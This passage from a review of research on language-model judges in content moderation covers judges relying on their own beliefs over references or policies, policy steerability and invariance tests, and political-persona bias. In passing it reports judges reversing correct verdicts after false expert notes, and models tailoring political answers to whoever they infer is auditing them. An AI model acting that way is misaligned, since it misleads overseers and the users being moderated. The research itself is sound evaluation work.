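Judges failed in more than one way. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the new reference. It also usually rejected the old answer, as it should have, so it accepted few answers of either kind. The small reasoning model Qwen-3-4B-think accepted 93% of the matching answers but also 76% of the old ones, which were wrong under the new reference. In moderation, a judge that behaved like GPT-4o would remove posts that the policy permits, and one that behaved like Qwen-3-4B-think would leave up true posts even when the policy forbids them.

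To check whether belief was the cause, Lee and colleagues found questions that a judge itself had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference answer. Accuracy then hardly fell, which suggests that the judges could grade against an altered key when they agreed with it. In the original tests, accuracy fell more when the swapped-in name was a famous person's and less when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. The latter result is mildly reassuring for posts about current events, because a judge's prior beliefs about them are likely to be weak.

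Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. Explicitly telling the judge to rely only on the reference reduced the fall on science questions with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2, but reduced it when the swap was plausible. In all 50 sampled cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge had cited its own knowledge against the reference.

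GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any set of questions, although the paper describes the problem as common to all the judges. GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, lost up to 41.1. Training to reason at length before answering may have helped GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B. The smaller Qwen improved only slightly, losing 40 points on science questions with reasoning and 44.3 without. Model size made no consistent difference.

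The random swaps also exaggerate the danger somewhat. A judge that is given Bing Russell as the name of Mowgli's enemy might reasonably treat it as a typing error, and platforms rarely write rules that absurd. Plausible swaps are closer to an unusual but sensible policy, and most judges did much better on them.

Wang and Stevenson (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, found that off-the-shelf models used as fact-checkers relied more on what they had already learned than on the evidence supplied, even when their verdicts were accurate. They then trained models on counterfactual evidence, so that remembering the answer was no longer enough to succeed. Across four sets of claims, these models' verdicts depended more on the evidence than those of models with standard training. Training can therefore reduce the reliance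 on prior knowledge, although instructions alone have done little.

Making a judge more deferential also risks making it defer to false claims. *Grounded but Not Immune*, the source of the earlier database example, tested four judges on the work of software agents, including the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false note from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67 to 75% of the cases where the two Claude models changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before adopting the expert's. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success.

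If judges of posts behave in the same way, a line such as "three users have reported this as false" could influence their decisions more than it should as evidence. A judge may thus reject an authoritative reference and accept an unsupported opinion. It needs to distinguish the parts of its prompt that have authority from those that don't, and a general instruction to trust the prompt does not make that distinction.

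### Experiments in which belief mattered less

Not every bias inside a system affects its verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied HerO, an open fact-checking system. A language model first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble these articles, turns what it finds into questions and answers, and gives a verdict. If the imaginary articles lean one way, the search might favor documents that lean the same way and so bias the verdict.

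Bakke and Heggelund created such a lean on purpose. For 500 claims, they told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or were balanced. Only 42% of the documents retrieved after either the supporting or the refuting articles appeared in both sets, but the verdicts changed little. After the supporting articles, the share of claims labelled "supported" rose by 4 percentage points from 28.4%, and the share labelled "refuted" fell by the same amount. Under the other two instructions, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

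This is good evidence that a fact-checking system can withstand a slanted search. It is weaker evidence about a slanted judge, because the researchers changed only the articles, and the model giving the verdict had the same beliefs throughout. A judge that ignored the articles and relied on those beliefs would also have produced stable verdicts. The articles clearly did matter, though, because the model answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500 claims without them, and the system did so for only 12 with them.

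Verdicts on individual claims can also change even when the totals stay stable. The four versions of the system gave three different verdicts on one claim about a politician's links to hospice fraud.

The model's judgments of harm did interfere at the writing stage. It refused to write some or all of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to write refuting ones for only two. A fact-checker designed to look for evidence on both sides would therefore search unevenly on exactly the claims where balance is hardest to achieve. In the ordinary version of HerO, which doesn't have the model write a supporting article, refusals affected only five claims.

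An experiment in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) challenges Zahraei and colleagues more directly. Nguyen and Salim gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, but models often said no when X was false. The models were checking whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

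Nguyen and Salim then added a reminder that the model's job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. In *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, the version of the study presented at a 2026 conference, this raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88% across nine models. In the later version, which has ten models, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. An instruction to check facts lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

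The models' reasoning fits this explanation. On false claims, models that checked the facts in their reasoning answered correctly 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The size of the problem varied greatly between models. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 93% to 100% correct on false claims, and a newer Qwen 3.5 model rose from 33% to 96%.

The right answer is always "yes" in this design, so any instruction that made models say yes more often would have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of "yes" in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes".

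A single sentence worked here, while four prompts failed to remove the gap in persuasiveness scores. One likely reason is that the prompt contains the answer to Nguyen and Salim's question, so the model only has to find it. A persuasiveness score can't be looked up this way, so the model's beliefs can affect it more. Some moderation rules, such as "Does the post cite a source for its health claim?", resemble Nguyen and Salim's task, and a reminder not to judge whether the claim is true might well be enough. Others, such as "Is the post likely to mislead people?", are more like scoring persuasiveness. Neither experiment tested moderation rules, so platforms would need to check this prediction.

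### From scores to removals, and from old models to new ones

The persuasiveness experiments don't measure how disagreement affects removals, which depends partly on how many posts lie near the threshold for removal. Suppose a platform removes posts that its judge rates 5 or higher for harm on a 7-point scale, and disagreement adds 1.5 points. A post that deserved a 4 would be removed, but one that deserved a 1 would stay up. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a judge that finds a false claim unpersuasive might conclude that the claim will mislead nobody and leave it up.

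Models also don't always act on their own ratings. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models false notices, such as requests for payment, along with simulated tools for carrying them out. The models first rated how credible each notice was. When the user then asked them to act on notices they had rated low, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 99%. Leaving out the rating step increased harmful actions by 15 points on average, so asking for a rating had changed what the models did. These models were acting as assistants and had a user's request to satisfy, which a moderation judge does not. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's rating, whether biased or sound, as proof of how it will decide.

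Another limit is that the models are old. Most of the models Zahraei and colleagues tested had fewer than 35 billion parameters, and newer models have replaced nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have repeated the persuasiveness test or the invented-person experiment on the frontier models of late 2026. Evidence from related tasks suggests that some stronger models would do better.

The closest comparison comes from syllogisms, where whether a conclusion follows from its premises is separate from whether it is true. A model judging the logic has to ignore the conclusion's truth, much as a moderation judge has to ignore a post's truth when a rule concerns something else. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on problems where logic and common sense agree with accuracy on problems where they conflict. Llama 3.2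 3B scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted. The drop was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 100% to 98.6%, and for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, from 99.2% to 98.4%.

Larger models and models trained to reason do not always show that improvement. Llama 3.3 70B lost 31.6 points in the same test, and Qwen3-Next 80B, a reasoning model, lost 28. *DERELAB* (2026), which tested how models revise their conclusions when new information contradicts them, similarly found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, though extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

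Logic problems have provably correct answers, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. A rule against "misleading" or "degrading" posts is vaguer, and a model that has learned to set aside its beliefs when solving logic problems may not do so when applying such a rule. GPT-5 was barely affected by swapped references, which is more encouraging because following a reference is more like following a policy, but those references were short and unambiguous. A direct test would ask a current model to apply a platform's policy to pairs of posts that differ in only one respect.

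## Experiments that change the written rule

Most of the experiments described so far changed the text the model judged. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the policy in the prompt. A judge that applies the policy should change its verdict whenever the new policy requires a different one, and otherwise keep it the same.

### Five policies for the same requests

Alloula and colleagues ran this test on 13 judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to judge safety. They judged three sets of chatbot requests: 779 in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 194 in English, and a sample from a public collection.

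For the multilingual and English sets, professional annotators recorded each request's topic and its severity (high or low). The researchers could then work out the correct verdict under any policy built from those topics and severities, without relabelling the requests. They compared five conditions.

| Policy in the prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever the judge considers unsafe |
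| Standard | High-severity misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence or hate |
| Swapped | As in the standard policy, except that all sexual content is unsafe and all self-harm content is safe |
| Stricter | Any mention of the five topics, even neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

Judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. Accuracy differed by about 2 points at most and was, if anything, slightly higher with the policy. The judges' own sense of harm evidently already matched the standard policy, so, as described earlier, an ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish a judge that follows the policy from one that follows its own beliefs.

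On the multilingual requests, the swapped and stricter policies required a different verdict in over 15% of cases, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% under the standard policy to 57.5% under the swapped policy and 54.1% under the stricter one. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on safe and on unsafe requests, so guessing scores 50%. On the English requests it fell much less, from 66.4% to 62.5% and 63.4%.

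Some judges were consistently more steerable than others, with GPT-5.2 among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability was not reliably connected with accuracy, so a platform can't find a steerable judge by picking the one with the best benchmark score. The prompts told the judges to answer without explaining themselves, and the results might differ for models allowed to reason about an unusual policy before answering.

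The ball-sports policy tested whether judges could follow a strange rule at all. On 240 generated texts about sports and unrelated subjects, most judges were over 95% accurate. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, which include hateful and sexual material but no sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most judges gave that verdict, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the requests wrong.

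Most judges called harmful material safe when the policy was about an unrelated subject, but they changed too few verdicts when a policy changed what was allowed within familiar topics. An unwillingness to call harmful material safe is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Perhaps a policy that lists self-harm, hate and sexual content looks so much like the policies in a model's training that the model repeats the verdicts it learned there. Alloula and colleagues did not test that explanation.

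### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

In another version of the test, judges sorted the same requests into categories 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The policy covered the same topics and drew the same distinctions, but the prompt never mentioned safety. The new wording made little difference under the standard policy. Under the swapped and stricter policies, steerability more than doubled, although the judges still changed fewer verdicts than they should have. The judges could therefore apply more of the altered rules than their "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts suggested.

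Changing more verdicts usually made the judges more accurate, but not always. Across the three sets of requests, with and without the chatbots' replies, there are ten comparisons between the two kinds of label under an altered policy. Numeric labels gave higher balanced accuracy in eight of them. The largest gain was on the multilingual requests under the swapped policy, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, about its level under the standard policy. The largest loss was on the replies to those requests under the stricter policy, where accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

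The prompts also differed in their instructions, not just their labels. The numbered prompt lists, topic by topic, which content belongs in category 1 and which in category 2. The safety prompt describes levels of severity, which the judge must combine with a general rule. Some of the improvement may come from the numbered prompt's clearer instructions. A platform could easily try both changes, but the 19-point loss is a good reason to check the results against human labels first.

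### Explaining new words

Alloula and colleagues also added explanations to the prompt to test how judges read a text. Each request in the English set contains slang or refers to an event after July 2024, a date close to many of the models' training cutoffs. One request uses "Bombakhalas", which the explanation defines as something crazy that is about to finish.

The explanations raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, the cheaper models Command A and Llama 3.1 70B scored close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explanations that belonged to other requests had almost no effect, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the gain.

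In the other four languages, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them. Judges were more likely to change a verdict when a request contained words that are rare on the web. Both results fit the idea that explanations help most when a model has a weak prior about what a text means.

A platform can therefore keep a judge up to date with a glossary of new slang, which costs far less than retraining. A glossary helps less with words the model already knows. For reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that explicit definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

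### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when the rule has stayed the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested for both faults. Its judges assessed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, rather than moderating posts. They read records of what the agents had done and decided whether the actions were safe under a policy with six criteria, one of which forbids sharing a user's data without authorisation.

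To count as policy-invariant in the study, a judge must give the same verdict when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Its verdicts must also move in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. Any remaining instability must occur mostly in cases on which people also disagree.

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even on the setting meant to prevent this. To separate that variation from the effect of the wording, the researchers ran each original prompt three times and calculated

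excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewording − share that change when the same prompt runs again

A flip here is a changed verdict. GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs. Without subtracting this disagreement, it would have looked like the judge most sensitive to wording, but after the subtraction it was the least sensitive of the four small judges in the main test.

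The rewordings changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions. One clause read "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization". In the version that puts the exception first, sharing is acceptable after authorisation, and any other sharing is a violation. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the meaning on six points, including scope, exceptions and who bears the burden of proof.

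The researchers also tested a real change of meaning by writing a strict and a lenient policy for the same six kinds of misconduct. In the strict one, they told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and in the lenient one, to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

| Judge | Verdicts changed from strict to lenient | Excess flip rate, same meaning | Share of flips on clear cases | Policy Invariance Score |
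|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 18% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 31% | 0.54 |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. The judges were clearly responding to the policy, but they may have changed too many verdicts. In 150 of the 200 cases, human labellers had given the same label under strict and lenient instructions, yet the four small judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on those cases. The labellers had followed the benchmark's own instructions rather than these two policies, so their labels are only a rough guide to how many verdicts should have changed.

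Rewordings with the same meaning had a smaller effect. Of these, moving the exceptions had the largest effect overall, with an excess flip rate of 9.1% in DeepSeek. The study presents this as the maximum, although its results also show 10.4% for Gemini after changes to sentence structure. Even irrelevant details, such as a version number and a review date, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". That range includes ordinary variation between runs, which could account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's 10.5%.

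GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the study, did much better. Rewording the prompt changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did, and all of its changes from strict to lenient went in the right direction. Results from one model can't show that larger models are generally more stable, but sensitivity to wording is evidently avoidable.

### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

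The study counts a flip as unreasonable if it follows a rewording with the same meaning and occurs on a clear case, one where the strict and lenient human labels agree. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound because some rewordings move an exception, which may give it more emphasis. Without those rewordings, the range is 15% to 34%.

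The shares are also hard to interpret because random flips would produce a substantial share of unreasonable ones. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, about two-thirds of the cases with both human labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording preserved the meaning. If flips were scattered at random, about 40% would therefore count as unreasonable (2/3 × 3/5), so the 31% for GPT-5.6-sol could be just variation between runs. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which was between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four small judges, is better evidence of a real fault.

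The Policy Invariance Score combines the three conditions in one number:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases)

A negative excess flip rate counts as zero, and so does a negative score. The researchers set the weights by how serious they considered each fault, and the 5 spreads the scores out so that the worst result is near zero. Gemini's score is given as a range because some of its replies were unreadable. It is 0.41 if those are left out and 0.03 if each counts as a flip.

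The separate measures are more informative than the total score, because most of the points a judge loses come from the share of its flips that fall on clear cases, regardless of how many flips there were. A judge that changed only two verdicts, one of them unreasonably, would score 0.25 even if it did everything else perfectly. GPT-5.6-sol loses all of its points this way and is rated "fragile", below GPT-5.4-mini, although its verdicts depended less on wording.

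The study's Judge Card reports those measures alongside the total. It also records the policy, the model version, the test date and the settings, which an auditor would need to repeat the test. The policy matters because the models' ranking changed under a second policy that the researchers wrote. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, and Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The date matters because companies update their models. When the researchers later repeated the original test, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48.

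### Why judges follow some changes and not others

Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed too few verdicts when the policy was swapped. The strict and lenient policies, by contrast, changed many verdicts. The likeliest explanation is that judges follow a change of threshold better than a change that contradicts their sense of what is harmful. The strict and lenient versions cover the same misconduct and differ in the threshold for a violation, while the swapped policy labels self-harm content safe, which contradicts what safety training teaches.

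The stricter policy is an awkward case because it also changes a threshold, yet the judges followed it badly. The reason may be that it requires them to call the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" unsafe, when a model has probably learned to encourage such questions. If so, how well a judge follows a new threshold depends on whether the threshold produces verdicts that conflict with what the model has learned.

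Other differences between the studies could explain the results. One compared two opposite extremes, while the other compared each altered policy with a moderate one. The strict and lenient policies also included instructions on which way to lean when in doubt. The studies have no models in common. Judges may also have weaker prior beliefs about an agent's actions than about a request for sexual content. Researchers would have to test both kinds of change with the same judges and texts to settle the question.

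If the explanation is right, a platform can probably make its judge more or less strict by editing a few sentences of its policy. A support forum that permits frank discussion of self-harm should be more careful, because its judge may keep removing posts the policy allows.

### Testing one criterion at a time

Real policies combine several criteria, and a post can break one without breaking the others. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one criterion at a time. The appearance criterion covers explicit, repeated or severe language. The intention criterion covers posts whose authors express, endorse or encourage harmful behaviour, and the guidance criterion covers posts that give practical instructions for it. Llama 3.1 70B flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with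 it?" under both the intention and guidance criteria. The question breaks the first but not the second, because it asks for instructions without giving any.

Existing datasets rarely have a separate label for each criterion, so Zhang and colleagues built a method called DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content) to produce these labels. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the models under test, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive words, support for the act described and step-by-step instructions. It was not given the criteria. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text breaks the guidance criterion if it scores above 3 for harmful themes and above 4 for either instructions or vivid detail.

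Five people checked 200 examples. Their majority verdict matched the DECO label in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for guidance.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 76% to 91% accurate on the datasets' original labels, which merge all kinds of harm. The separate criteria were much harder, especially in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When the intention and guidance criteria called for different verdicts on the same ToxicChat text, the four models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models often gave the same answer under both criteria, so one of the two had to be wrong. In the other three datasets, they got both right in 22% to 53% of such cases.

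The errors also varied by criterion. Under the appearance criterion, models flagged mild swearing such as "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the criterion allows it. Under the intention criterion, they missed many violations. GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the violations in a set of online comments, and Gemini caught 25%.

Some of those misses are debatable. One comment argues against admitting more Somali refugees and makes hostile generalisations about them. DECO labels it a violation, but the criterion in the models' prompt is about encouraging harmful behaviour, and a careful reader could conclude that the comment doesn't do that. The people who checked the labels also agreed with one another on intention only 71% of the time. The result for guidance and intention together is more secure, because it remained when the researchers made the formulas stricter or more lenient.

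These failures resemble those under the swapped policy because the models again seem to judge how harmful a text is overall instead of whether it meets the criterion. They don't prove that the models' beliefs are responsible, since a model might also misread the text because it can't tell a request for instructions from the instructions themselves.

### Unusual rules and ordinary posts

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave over 20 models four sets of rules for different online spaces, a test closer to everyday moderation. Each set permits whatever it does not forbid. A general insult breaks the rules for shopping reviews but not those for live chat about esports. The models often failed to adjust their verdicts, especially when a rule departed from general safety norms.

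The labels in that test may share the bias the test was meant to detect. Three language models labelled the 2,000 texts, and people decided only when all three disagreed. If the models shared a bias against insults, they could have labelled permitted comments as violations, and the test would then have counted a judge's correct decisions as errors.

Results on real posts are more encouraging. In the Bluesky tests, Majumdar and colleagues first gave models only short definitions of each violation, then added the detailed rules. The added detail roughly halved the share of randomly chosen posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Models changed only 4 to 5% of their labels as the policy text varied, but so few posts break the rules that a small number of changes can remove many wrongful flags. Bluesky's categories, such as threats and graphic violence, are ones that models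 already treat as harmful. The tests therefore show that detailed rules help a judge apply familiar categories more accurately, but not whether it would follow an unusual rule.

Models trained specifically for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with that policy. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept whatever policy a platform supplies, flagged 34% of the random posts, although only 2.7% broke the rules.

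## Experiments on political leaning and hate speech

A model can have a political leaning that doesn't affect which posts it flags. A political questionnaire can measure the leaning, but researchers have to look at the model's verdicts on posts to find out whether the leaning affects moderation.

### Measuring a model's leaning

The Political Compass Test, a widely used questionnaire, has been online since 2001. Respondents rate 62 statements by choosing one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They receive two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

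Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. On average, the larger models scored as libertarian left, as other models had in several earlier studies. Gemma 3 27B gave left-leaning answers to economic statements 71% of the time. The scores also depended on how the researchers ran the test, and changing the language alone often moved them by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

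The asker's apparent identity can have a much larger effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to 500 survey questions with those of US Democrats and Republicans. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. It changed by at most five points when the asker claimed to be an academic auditor.

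The study's title gives its explanation, that models infer who is testing them and tailor their answers to what that person would like. The result for the academic fits this explanation, since a model that already assumed an academic was asking would not change its answers. It would also fit a model that doesn't adjust to academics. Either way, moderation prompts rarely mention anyone's party, so it is hard to predict from these surveys which way an AI judge would lean.

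### No agreed neutral point

Calling a model biased implies comparing it with a neutral position, but people don't agree on which position is neutral. The middle of the political compass is just the zero point of its scoring formula, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that the average citizen sits there. A view that is mainstream in one country may also be partisan in another. Comparing a model with Democrats and Republicans avoids the need for a neutral position, but makes the result depend on two American parties. Even a model that answered every factual question correctly could come out closer to one of them.

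Models with no political position also score near the center. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero because its answers leaned left and right equally often, as random answers would.

Telling a model to answer as a centrist doesn't necessarily make it neutral. When Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B this instruction, the share of "strongly" answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. The model mostly expressed the same views more mildly. A judge has to choose between "violates" and "allowed", so a milder tone would make no difference to a user whose post it removes.

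A moderation judge is even-handed if it applies the rule equally strictly to abuse of either side, even if its own political views are not midway between the two parties. Researchers can test whether it is equally strict.

### Giving the judge a political persona

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, used persona prompts, which instruct a model to judge as a described person would. They started with 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people and had six open models take the Political Compass Test as each of them. For each model, they then selected the 100 most extreme personas from each corner of the compass to judge general hate speech, and the 200 most extreme from each end of the economic scale to judge political abuse.

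Some of these personas are openly political, such as a socialist who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality. Others are not, such as a sports fan in the libertarian left group who doesn't follow college basketball. A persona's position depends entirely on how the model answered in that role, so the groups partly reflect the model's guesses about which people hold which views.

The models then judged posts using these personas. On 10,000 posts about groups such as women, Muslims and white people, the three text models were 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate with personas than without, averaged over all personas. Three models that also take images judged 458 memes. Two of them were less accurate with personas by about a point or less, and the smallest Qwen model was less accurate by 6.5 points.

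Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the text posts was stable across personas, but its strictness varied. It flagged 31.5% of the posts as authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% as libertarian-left ones, a difference of about 520 posts out of 10,000. Based on the precision that Civelli and colleagues report, roughly 210 of the additional flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so accuracy differed by only one point (78.9% and 77.9%). A platform that checked only accuracy would hardly notice the change, even though it would affect hundreds of users.

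### Abuse aimed at one's own side

For the political test, the text models judged 688 Reddit posts attacking groups such as Democrats, communists and conservatives. Human labellers had marked all of them as hateful. Two Llama 70B personas from the same side gave the same verdict on 79% of the posts, and two from opposite sides did so on 70%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.583 for same-side pairs and 0.414 for opposite-side pairs. Without the 25 posts on which every persona agreed, it was 0.563 and 0.387. The gap was much smaller on the general posts, where kappa was 0.878 and 0.840.

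Personas from the same political side differed on a fifth of the posts, so politics explains only part of the disagreement. The direction of the differences is more informative. The table shows the share of abusive posts each model flagged when judging as left-wing and as right-wing personas.

| Target of the abuse | Llama 3.1 8B, left / right | Qwen2.5 32B, left / right | Llama 3.1 70B, left / right |
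|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
| Democrats | 55% / 42% | 50% / 44% | 65% / 49% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |
| Right-wingers | 57% / 43% | 44% / 50% | 63% / 76% |

Within each row, both groups of personas judged the same posts, so the posts can't explain the difference. In the small Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more of the abuse aimed at every group. In the two larger models, each side flagged more of the abuse aimed at itself than the other side did. Civelli and colleagues call this a defensive bias and suggest that it grows with model size. The evidence for this trend is weak, however, because only the two Llama models share a design.

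Because every post in this test was a violation, the results show which side's abuse a judge would miss more often. They don't show whether it would wrongly remove more of one side's permitted posts, which is what people usually mean by political censorship. Civelli and colleagues also compared the personas only with each other on these posts, so it remains unknown whether Llama 70B without a persona would judge more like its left-wing personas, its right-wing ones, or neither.

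The prompt is a larger problem for applying the results to real moderation. According to the prompt, the model's analysis "must reflect their likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", where "their" refers to the persona. The prompt also mentioned "specific guidelines" but included none. The model therefore had to predict how a partisan would react, and real partisans disagree about what platforms should remove. A model that defended its persona's side may have just been playing the role well. The personas might have mattered much less if the prompt had included a platform's policy and the model had been instructed to apply it.

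The experiment suggests that models can give partisan verdicts when prompted to, and that the usual accuracy figures may not reveal this. Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, draws a broader conclusion than the experiment supports in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), warning of an "underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives".

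### Experiments in which personas mattered less

Eight months earlier, members of the same team had reported that political personas made almost no difference. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) tested 60 personas on IDEFICS-3, a small model that accepts images. On 1,000 memes, agreement (kappa) was 0.863 between personas from the same corner of the political compass and 0.851 between personas from different corners.

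The two papers report nearly the same measurements for this model, even though they seem to disagree. In the later paper, IDEFICS-3 had a kappa of 0.863 within corners and 0.843 across them, again on memes. Testing 400 personas instead of 60 was enough to show that the gap was statistically significant, but it was only 0.02. The larger gaps came from bigger models and from posts about politics.

Memorisation doesn't explain the lack of an effect in the earlier study. IDEFICS-3 had probably seen many of that study's main memes during training, since it was about 91% accurate on them but only 62% accurate in the later paper on memes from the same collection's test set. A persona is unlikely to change the answers of a model that remembers them. The researchers had anticipated this problem and repeated the experiment on test memes, where the gap was even smaller (0.831 and 0.828).

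The researchers also labelled the personas explicitly as left-wing or right-wing to strengthen them, but this produced only a modest split in this model. On the memes, agreement between the two sides was still 0.875. On a collection of tweets with images, it was 0.807 between the sides, compared with 0.849 among left-wing personas and 0.859 among right-wing ones.

Debevc and colleagues found something similar with text. Personas moved Gemma 3 12B's economic score across most of the scale, from −7.42 as a Marxist to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The study's eight models then judged 13,320 posts concerning ten identity groups; half of the posts were hateful. Across political personas, the average probability that a model assigned to "hate" had a standard deviation of at most 0.13. In most models, rewording the instructions changed this probability about as much.

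These averages combine all ten groups, so they would largely hide a defensive bias. If a persona raised a model's score for attacks on Christians and lowered it for attacks on Muslims by the same amount, the average would not change. The result therefore shows that a questionnaire score is a poor guide to overall strictness, but it is much weaker evidence about whom the judge protects. Even without a persona, models differ in how well they detect abuse of different groups, as the next section discusses.

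Some small models barely change their judgments when given a different persona. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had models judge political tweets as four political personas in three languages. Gemma 3 4B rated "offensive" the more likely label in 2,621 of 3,564 cases (74%), and the tendency appeared with every persona, including those meant to play offensiveness down. For users moderated by this model, its general strictness would be a greater risk than its political leaning.

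### Safety training and resistance to personas

Models trained heavily to avoid harmful output seem harder to sway. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared such models with "uncensored" ones, which have had little safety training, on explicit and implicit hate speech. The safety-trained models changed their verdicts less when given political personas. They were also more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%.

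The 2025 version of the paper reported a much larger advantage, with the safety-trained models at 78.7%. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution that they compared models as released, so the difference may not come from safety training alone. Still, their results count against the idea that removing a model's safety training would make it a more objective judge.

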